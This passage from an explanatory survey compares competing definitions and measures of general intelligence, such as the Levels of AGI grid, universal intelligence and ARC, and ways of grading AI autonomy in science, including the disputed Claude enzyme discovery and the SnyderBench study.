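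Learning is probably the most important disputed item. The general column requires the ability to learn new skills, but Morris and colleagues left open whether a system must pass specific learning tasks. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from their current input. A language model can pick up the rules of an invented card game from a page of instructions, but it won't remember them in a new conversation unless someone supplies them again. If this counts as learning a skill, the best models could well belong at level 2 or higher. But there is good reason to keep them at level 1 if the skill must last, as it would in a new employee.

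Many tasks also lack a proper comparison with people. The OECD, which has its own framework for rating AI, points out that well-known sources such as Stanford's AI Index report test scores without relating them to human abilities. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition. They also warn that many good tests are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data.

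Where the data exist, Morris, Altman and colleagues compare a model with people by subtracting the average human score from the model's score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. On a 2025 American mathematics contest with a maximum score of 15, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99 standard deviations above average. If human scores follow a bell curve, that is about the 98th percentile. On a set of visual puzzles, the same model was 1.02 standard deviations below average, at about the 15th percentile.

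In the grid's terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro was Expert at contest mathematics and below Competent at the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached about the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 68th on the puzzles. If those were the only two tasks on the list, Gemini 3 Pro would already have been Competent AGI. Morris, Altman and colleagues meant the numbers only as an illustration. The mathematics percentiles compare the models with people they treat as experts, while the puzzle percentiles compare them with a more ordinary sample. The contest also can't identify a superhuman system, because a perfect 15 would be only 2.5 standard deviations above average.

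The choice of comparison group alone could change a model's level. The original grid compares models with skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and Genewein and colleagues write of the "median human". These standards are very different for specialised work. A model that answers tax questions better than half of all adults may do worse than nearly every accountant. The best models would reach level 2 much more easily if they were compared with the general public than with people who do each task for a living.

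Some critics would not call a system generally intelligent, however well it scored on benchmarks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better scores don't show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the available tests don't cover all of them. Morris and colleagues' first principle implies, however, that a missing structure affects a system's level only if it causes failures on some tasks, and those tasks then belong in the test.

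On current evidence, the strongest models would probably earn at least level 2 on a list of short written tasks with clear answers, even against skilled adults. They might not reach it on a list that gave a lot of weight to lasting learning or to the kinds of social judgement that existing tests barely cover. The grid's designers wanted realistic, open-ended tasks, which is closer to the second list, but they didn't write a list themselves.

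"Levels of AGI" calls for a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. It also says that a system hasn't reached a level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do but the system can't. Read strictly, this would let a sceptic deny a system a level indefinitely by finding one more failure, which conflicts with the paper's view that the pass mark should be below 100%. A fixed pass mark would remove the conflict, but someone would have to set it.

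*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the grid of breadth and performance with treating generality explicitly, but notes that there is no established procedure for changing its levels or tests and that these decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind. The company develops the Gemini models that the tests would grade. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues opened a public contest to build some of the missing tests, which could bring in outsiders. They also recommend that an independent third party audit the tests and the results.

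## Whether general AI is already here or a mistaken idea

Morris and colleagues treated AGI as a sensible goal that no public system had reached by 2023. Some researchers think language models have already reached it. Others think that nothing, including people, is generally intelligent, and that the field should aim for something else.

### The case that AGI has arrived

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, predicted that people would come to see ChatGPT, Claude and similar models as flawed but true examples of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's computers, but it was general-purpose because it could run programs with loops and conditions, which let people use it for many kinds of calculation.

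They found these models general in five respects: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input they take (such as text and images), the languages they use and the instructions they can follow. The last matters most to the argument. A user can invent a task, such as finding "equiantonyms", or opposites with the same number of letters (like "give" and "take"), and a model can try it without further training. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers planned, however many there are.

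Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models made up citations and got simple sums wrong. They also warned that exam results can mislead, because developers may tune a model to the kinds of question in the exam. But they thought many critics were objecting to how the models worked, for example because neural networks don't reason with explicit symbols. They replied that a good test of ability should be enough to judge a system, however it is built.

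Morris and colleagues agreed that AGI must be general but also required reliable performance. A model that can write code or do mathematics but often gets it wrong isn't yet general enough by their standard. They placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at "Emerging AGI", the lowest AI level of their grid, so the disagreement was partly about whether that level should be called AGI.

The reply also reveals a weakness in the ENIAC comparison. A slow computer with a correct program still gets the right answer eventually, whereas a chatbot that gets a long multiplication wrong has failed to do it.

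By February 2026 models had become much more reliable, and the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a stronger case in a comment in *Nature*. They asked for depth as well as breadth, meaning strong performance in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains, they first set aside four things that they think general intelligence doesn't require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking and abilities beyond those of people. Then they sorted the evidence into three tiers:

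1. **Turing-test level.** This requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate study from March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
2. **Expert level.** This requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. **Superhuman level.** This requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

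Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They didn't require the third, because hardly any people reach it. Results such as the Navier–Stokes proof mentioned above suggest that models have since begun to reach it.

Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the article. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough table listing a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test without being intelligent. No one could build such a table, but his point is that good answers alone don't prove intelligence, because how a system produced them also matters.

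Maudlin's point is partly Searle's old question about understanding, which can be set aside if we only care about what systems can do. But the point also applies to evidence of ability. Chen and colleagues complain that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models already provide. We have good reason to do so, because someone who can solve PhD-level chemistry problems can almost certainly also plan a trip and remember what a colleague said yesterday. We know this from long experience with people but can't safely assume it about a model, so asking for more evidence from a machine isn't necessarily biased.

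Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". When critics say that this requires a body, Chen and colleagues call the objection human-centred and point to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story replied that their own definition is human-centred, so any human cognitive tasks that involve movement should count. Chen and colleagues could solve this problem by excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

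*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on a philosophy blog, casts doubt on whether the question has a single answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Chen and colleagues assume that people, at least, are generally intelligent. They set aside the view that nobody is, as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

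### The case that nothing is general

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the idea of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a remark he made on a podcast in December 2025. He then developed the argument with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026).

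Goldfeder and colleagues think people seem general for two reasons. An educated adult can do many different things, and humanity as a whole can train specialists in anything from medicine to plumbing. They use chess to challenge both. Most educated adults play far worse than a grandmaster. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer, and seems good only because we compare him with other people. LeCun thinks this is because strong chess requires searching through a huge number of possible moves, and human brains don't have enough memory for that. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and we rarely notice what we can't do.

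However, the chess argument is about performance more than breadth. Carlsen may be far below the best possible level of chess, but a person who can learn chess, Portuguese and carpentry to a useful standard still has a wide range. Stockfish plays chess much better than Carlsen but can't learn Portuguese or carpentry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun that it is amazing people could invent chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

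Hassabis's main objection, which Elon Musk endorsed, was that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He bases this definition on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any other computer can. He considers both brains and the large models behind today's AI to be approximate Turing machines.

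Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither general nor universal. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both standards seem too extreme. Hassabis's is too easy to meet, because a laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. He doesn't seem to rely on it himself. He counts the models inside current systems as approximate Turing machines, but in January 2026 he described those systems as "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). He presumably also wants them to perform well in practice.

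Goldfeder and colleagues apply a standard that is impossible to meet. Suppose the problem is to sort objects into two groups using 100 yes-or-no facts about each. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations of facts, and a complete rule must give an answer for each. Most possible rules follow no pattern, so writing one down would take a list of about 10³⁰ answers, more than all the world's computers could store. No finite system will learn more than a tiny fraction of such rules. But people have almost no use for rules without a pattern, so being unable to learn them is a poor reason to call people narrow.

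### A formula for universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter precisely define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change strategy.

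The formula adds up an agent's results in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- **π** is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
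- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

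Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would say that 10 comes next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. On an intelligence test, the correct answer is 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

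Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess, but it scores very low on this measure because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. They also suspect that people might not score especially high, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. This view is closer to LeCun's than to Hassabis's.

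Nobody can compute Υ exactly. Finding K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program that might describe the same environment, but some of these programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones will stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate Υ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but any practical test can cover only a finite sample of environments.

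Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible, because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. This objection isn't quite fair, since the formula ranks agents without requiring any of them to reach the maximum. Their objection that the definition is hard to measure against is stronger, and Legg and Hutter conceded the difficulty.

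The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, because simple environments aren't necessarily important. Looking after a sick child would take an enormous program to describe, so it would count for almost nothing. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. If a change of language made one environment's description 10 bits longer, its weight would fall by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected such differences to be small for any reasonable language.

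### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as showing that no single general-purpose learning method works best for every problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes one of several versions, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. In this version, when each case has two possible answers, every learning method is right about exactly 50% of unseen cases, averaged equally over all possible problems.

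Suppose, for example, that someone has four mushrooms and knows which of the first three are poisonous. If every combination of "poisonous" and "safe" is equally likely, the fourth mushroom has an even chance of being poisonous, whatever the first three are. Every way of guessing will then be right half the time on average.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't favour specialised methods over general ones. A specialised method also averages 50% over all possible problems, the same as tossing a coin. A method can beat chance only on problems with patterns that suit it, so its success on real problems depends on how far they share such patterns. Real mushrooms do have patterns, since those of the same species tend to be equally poisonous.

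*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects to using the theorem against general methods because, if all problems are equally likely, training examples contain no information about new cases. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) considers the assumption that all problems are equally likely absurd for the real world, which is full of structure.

Goldblum and colleagues tested how much structure different problems share. They measured it by compression, because a computer can store data in less space only if the data has a pattern. At most about one in a thousand random strings can be shortened by 11 bits or more, while real datasets often shrink a great deal.

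In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases, even though the data looked nothing like photographs. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 was more likely to produce simple number sequences than complicated ones, and this tendency was stronger in larger versions. Even language models with random, untrained values showed the same tendency.

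This is good evidence that one learning method can work across many fields, but it doesn't prove that one trained model can be the best in all of them. Bender's distinction between a general type of algorithm and the specialised systems trained with it applies here. The same kind of network might learn both protein shapes and airline delays, but developers might still do better to train a separate model for each.

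Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system with a fixed amount of energy can devote more to each task if it learns only a few. If it tried to learn infinitely many, the share per task would approach zero. But most definitions of AGI require only the range of human tasks, and a system can use what it learns from one task on others. A model that has learned English grammar can use it to summarise a contract, write a story or explain a diagnosis.

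They accept that training a model on one task can make it better at another, but warn that it can also make it worse. As further evidence for specialisation, they point to models that send each input to specialised parts of the network, as SpikingBrain's larger model does. But this specialisation is internal, and the whole system can still handle a very wide range of tasks.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

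Goldfeder and colleagues propose that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) instead of AGI. A system with SAI could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build "world models", which predict how a situation will change, but their definition doesn't require any particular design.

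Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and measurable. It isn't clear that SAI meets these criteria much better than the definitions they reject. "Any task humans can do" is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI, and many people would call a system AGI if it could learn to beat humans at everything. Measuring learning speed also requires choosing the tasks, since a system might learn a card game in minutes and take years to learn surgery, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks are useful. Their main change is to judge a system by what it can learn instead of what it can already do.

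Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that generality has no meaning without a choice of tasks. One of his measures is a system's average performance over a set of tasks, weighted by how often each occurs, with limits on time, memory and other resources. The same abilities can therefore earn very different scores on different mixes of tasks, as with the invented System B above. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" is undefined, not false, until someone specifies the tasks, their weights, the measure of success and the resources. The same applies to the claim that people are general.

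### Chollet's measure of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues say SAI is closest to a definition that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, which runs tests based on his ideas, defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

Efficiency here depends on three things besides the skill itself: what the system started with (its "priors"), how much practice or data it has had, and how different the new tasks are from what it already knew. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after 200 games and the other after 20 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is much more intelligent. He thinks ordinary test scores don't show this difference, because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data.

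Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that someone who takes ten years to master chess is just as good at it as someone who takes one. This is true of chess, but the faster learner will probably cope better when the next task is unfamiliar. An employer should care mostly about skill when the job is fixed, but more about learning speed when next year's jobs are unknown.

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure learning with puzzles that need little outside knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. That year's competition winner scored 55.5% with limited computing resources. The 2025 winner scored 24.03% on the harder second version.

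The third version consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a system can score low by taking many more actions than people as well as by failing. The result also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

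A language model's learning efficiency is hard to calculate because it depends on whether training data counts as experience. If it does, the model learns very inefficiently, since it has read far more than any person could. If training data is instead part of the model's starting point, as evolution is for people, the model can look quite efficient, because it can learn an invented game from a page of rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's case for generality relies on this kind of learning, which happens after training.

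Learning efficiency may also be only part of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats it as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it. A doctor with 30 years' experience may learn new skills more slowly than a student but still make much better judgements.

### One claim, six verdicts

In June 2026, the management researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and compared how it would fare under different definitions of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts the definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and adds a sixth position that rejects the idea of a single definition.

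| Family | What counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Better results than people on a set of tasks | Can certify it, if the tasks are broad enough and the results hold |
| Economic | Ability to do most paid work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Levels of capability | Place on a scale such as the Levels of AGI grid | Not certified; the systems were only "Emerging" |
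| Psychometric | Matching an educated adult across a full range of mental abilities | Not certified, because of serious weaknesses such as long-term memory |
| Learning efficiency | Acquiring new skills, as Chollet proposes | Not certified, because of low scores on new puzzles |
| Deflationary | No single definition | Declines to answer yes or no |

Only performance-based definitions could support the claim that general AI is already here. The claim failed under psychometric definitions, even though both kinds can compare AI with a well-educated adult. Performance-based definitions require a system to beat that adult on chosen tasks, while psychometric ones require it to match the adult in every area. Someone who says that AI is "smarter than an educated adult" may have shown only that it does better on chosen tasks, but leave listeners believing that it matches the adult in every area.

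The comparison illustrates how much the answer depends on definitions, but it isn't a neutral judgement of whether AGI has arrived, because Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked whether others would reach the same results. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may differ for newer models.

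Aguilera Briones may also have treated the performance family unfairly when rating each family on five criteria, such as whether it requires breadth and whether it can be tested. Each of the other four measurement families was represented by a published definition, such as OpenAI's charter or the Levels of AGI. For performance, Aguilera Briones constructed a typical version that didn't specify the tasks or the people to compare with, then marked it down for leaving them out. Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires strong results across several named fields, would probably have scored better on breadth.

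Definitions of AGI have also had commercial consequences. According to Aguilera Briones, some of Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until AGI arrived. At first, OpenAI would decide when that had happened. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

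## The view that "scientific" describes a degree of autonomy

AI systems take part in research whether or not any of them counts as AGI. Some researchers therefore judge how scientific a system is by how much of the research it does without people. On this view, "scientific" describes a system's role, so the same language model can be a writing aid in one laboratory and close to a researcher in another.

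This avoids a problem in Waslekar's ranking, where Grok 4 would change tiers depending on whether it was drafting an email or working inside Spacer. It also moves AlphaFold from the top of the ranking to near the bottom, because people choose which protein to study and decide what the prediction means.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives a detailed version of this view. Ross King, whose teams built the laboratory robots Adam and Eve, reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that combine substantial parts of the scientific process. Such a system forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. A model doesn't qualify just by making valuable predictions or writing a research paper.

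Adam studied what individual genes do in yeast. It stored background knowledge and rival hypotheses as statements in formal logic and picked experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses. It then used robots to run the experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis.

Suppose either gene A or gene B lets yeast make a certain nutrient, and each has a 50% probability of being the responsible gene. The robot grows yeast without gene A on food that lacks the nutrient, and the yeast grows poorly. If this result has a 90% chance when gene A is responsible and a 10% chance when gene B is, the probability for gene A rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. The system can then choose its next experiment based on the new probabilities.

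King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through cycles of this kind. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds as possible drugs and used each round of results to choose what to test next, with less emphasis on explicit rival hypotheses.

### Six levels of autonomy

King grades systems by how much people intervene:

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Example |
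|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Only the calculations or searches that people request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | BLAST, which finds similar DNA or protein sequences in databases |
| 1: Task autonomy | One bounded scientific task | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result | AlphaFold |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Several linked tasks, which may include proposing hypotheses or experiments | Control the research and step in repeatedly to select, approve or pass on information | Robin, a group of language-model agents that proposes biology experiments and analyses the results |
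| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments and learns from them, within a set question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits | Eve |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Poses its own smaller questions, investigates them and reports conclusions within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points for review | Perhaps The AI Scientist, a 2024 system for machine-learning research, in software only |
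| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Finds important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and carries out long programmes | Nothing within the discovery process | None; an invented example is a system that decides ageing is the problem to work on and devises new instruments to study it |

King doesn't assign systems to the levels, and some of these placements are debatable. AlphaFold could be at level 0, since it too carries out a calculation that someone requests. The AI Scientist may fit level 3 better than level 4. It generates ideas, tests them by running code and writes up the results, which suggests level 4, but King considers its insights mostly incremental and tightly limited by the code it starts from. Level 5 is empty because, in his view, even the best current systems fall short of an excellent human scientist in range, depth and independence.

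The levels don't measure merit. King warns that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system does trivial or incorrect work. He recommends reporting a system's autonomy separately from its capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk.

AlphaFold is probably the best illustration that a system's autonomy is separate from the value of its results. Its database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and its developers shared a Nobel Prize, yet its autonomy is level 1 at most. A system that spent years investigating a minor question and got the answer wrong could be far more autonomous.

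The warning fits less well at the top of the scale, Level 5, which includes some scientific judgement as well as independence. A system at that level can identify important problems and create new concepts, so one that could only think of trivial questions wouldn't reach it, however little help it had.

A system's level also depends on how people use it. A laboratory may closely supervise a very capable system for safety or legal reasons, which lowers its level without changing what it can do.

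### Tool, analyst and scientist

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap sponsored by the US Department of Energy, uses a simpler scale with three levels, taken from recent surveys of the field. An AI system is a tool if it does well-defined tasks under direct supervision, an analyst if it conducts analysis within boundaries that people set, and a scientist if it formulates hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry on its own.

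The two schemes would order some systems differently:

| System | Level from 0 to 5 | Place on the three-step ladder |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 0 or 1 | Tool |
| Robin | 2 | Scientist |
| Eve | 3 | Analyst |
| The AI Scientist | 3 or 4 | Scientist |

Robin ranks above Eve on the three-step ladder because it proposes hypotheses, but below Eve on the six-level scale because people have to run its laboratory experiments. A system can be much more independent in having ideas than in carrying them out, or the reverse. The three-step ladder gives more weight to ideas. The six-level scale is more useful for deciding how many people a laboratory still needs and when they should step in.

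Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no AI agent had verifiably made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment from start to finish. The agents that reasoned most independently relied on people for physical experiments, and the systems that ran a complete cycle without people did so only on computers.

Novelty was also hard to establish. According to the published correction to one widely cited materials science result, its "novel" compounds were new to a prediction platform rather than to science. In another celebrated case, an AI system worked out a biological mechanism that a human laboratory had already established but not yet published. A similar dispute began two months later.

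### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. It contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a row of regularly spaced DNA repeats. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a major gene-editing method, as an unusual pattern of repeats in bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with finding the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists", but says its function is unknown.

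People chose the question. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical paper, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they picked reverse transcriptases as a test case. Conventional search programs sort DNA by features specified in advance, so they miss other oddities. The researchers wanted to know whether language models would notice these, as a human expert might.

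By the company's account, Claude guided most of the search. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a Chinese news report, describes how it went:

1. The researchers started with one prompt, which asked Claude to look through a large collection of DNA sequences for new reverse transcriptases worth attention.
2. The agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They narrowed nearly 200,000 reverse transcriptases down to about 3,500 candidate systems, and then to 20.
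3. One agent read the raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase and noticed the repeats. It counted them, compared the enzyme with known families and searched the literature.
4. The agent submitted the result for human review as a possible new system.
5. Human scientists tested it in a laboratory and found that the repeats produce a set of different short RNAs.

People and Claude both contributed to the interpretation. Claude recognised that the repeats were unusual and suggested that they belonged to a new system. People reviewed the suggestion and did all the laboratory work, and they still have to find out what the system does. Anthropic also describes its agents as collaborating with people at every step, which is a more modest claim than saying that Claude made the discovery.

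Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the company's account. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers had been studying the same structures since 2022. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude.

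In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mestre considers the finding essentially the same as the team's unpublished work. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

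The level of autonomy depends on which account is right and on what counts as an experiment:

| If this is what happened | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People told the agents to look for this kind of repeat, or picked out the candidate themselves | 1 | Claude did a bounded search and people supplied the main idea |
| The company's account is right, and the laboratory work counts as part of the research | 2 | Claude linked several tasks, but people reviewed its proposal and ran the experiments |
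| The company's account is right, and only the computer search counts | Arguably 3 | Claude chose analyses and acted on the results within a question that people had set |

None of these accounts supports level 4, because a system at that level would also run the experiments and synthesize the results. Level 2 seems to fit the current evidence best. On the three-step ladder, Claude would probably count as a scientist if it proposed something new to investigate, as the company says, and as a tool or analyst if people directed it to the repeats.

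Autonomy doesn't depend on who found the system first. If two astronomers independently discover the same comet, the second has still done all the work of finding it. But if the Copenhagen team's ideas had somehow reached Claude, people would have contributed an important part of the discovery, even if nobody at Anthropic guided the agents.

Yoon and colleagues report that session transcripts show Claude identifying the repeats directly from the DNA. This is good evidence that an agent noticed them, but weaker evidence that people gave it little help. The choice of enzymes, the database and the wording of the prompt could all have made the find more likely. If the team had tried several prompts and kept the one that worked, that would also have been guidance. The company has a commercial interest in showing that Claude needed little help, and Mestre has an interest in getting credit for years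 of work.

King proposes that every scientific claim from an AI system should come with a machine-readable record that separates human contributions from machine ones. A complete record, including unsuccessful runs, would probably settle most of the argument about guidance, but not whether the agent or its users deserve to be called the discoverer. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, from the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, reports that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like microscopes. Critics reply that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools.

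### Designing studies and choosing questions

Scientists often keep the choice of question for themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. When exploring a new direction, scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the question or idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They could do this because the models choose questions badly, or because scientists enjoy choosing them.

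*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with a leading political scientist at both designing studies and choosing questions. Hall and Myers named the test SnyderBench after Jim Snyder, one of Hall's former advisers and a frequent coauthor of his.

They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good work. They then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, which produced more than 260 usable proposals. Graders compared these with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models, and others were PhD candidates who didn't know Snyder's work well.

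For each pair, the graders judged which design would answer its own research question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important if nobody knew the answer yet.

Early models usually generated weak study designs, such as comparing states that adopted a policy with states that didn't. Those states might differ in many other ways, so the comparison couldn't isolate the policy's effect. Newer models generated designs based on natural experiments, in which something outside the researcher's control creates a fair comparison. For example, a study could compare districts where a candidate barely won with districts where a similar candidate barely lost.

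GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all leading models from January 2026 onwards won more often than they lost. In the Chinese trade report *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, 杨 (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's win rate at 93%. The models did much worse at choosing questions. No OpenAI model won more than half of those comparisons, and only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder.

The design result is impressive, but it doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would do better research than Snyder today. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, while a 2026 model can draw on methods that researchers have developed since. The graders also judged proposals, not finished studies, and a clever natural experiment is no use if the records it needs don't exist or the candidates who barely won turn out to be unusual.

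The result on questions is harder to interpret because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which were better. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether quality is a meaningful concept here. They also suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person came up with it. That preference can't easily explain the scores, since the graders didn't know which proposals came from people, although they might have guessed from the style.

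If the graders had judged at random, each model would have won about half of its comparisons. Scores well below half suggest that the graders shared some standard, though perhaps mainly the language models among them did. The comparison was also demanding, because it set each model's ordinary attempts against highly cited papers from one expert's whole career. A fairer test might ask Snyder for 15 new ideas in an afternoon, or let each model discard its worst ideas.

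The TASTE benchmark, from an Anthropic fellowship programme, offers some evidence that experts can agree about the quality of research ideas. Researchers compared pairs of AI safety research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test used only the judgements they were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs. Estimated human agreement on these pairs was 77%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. The confidence filter would tend to remove harder pairs, on which experts may still disagree.

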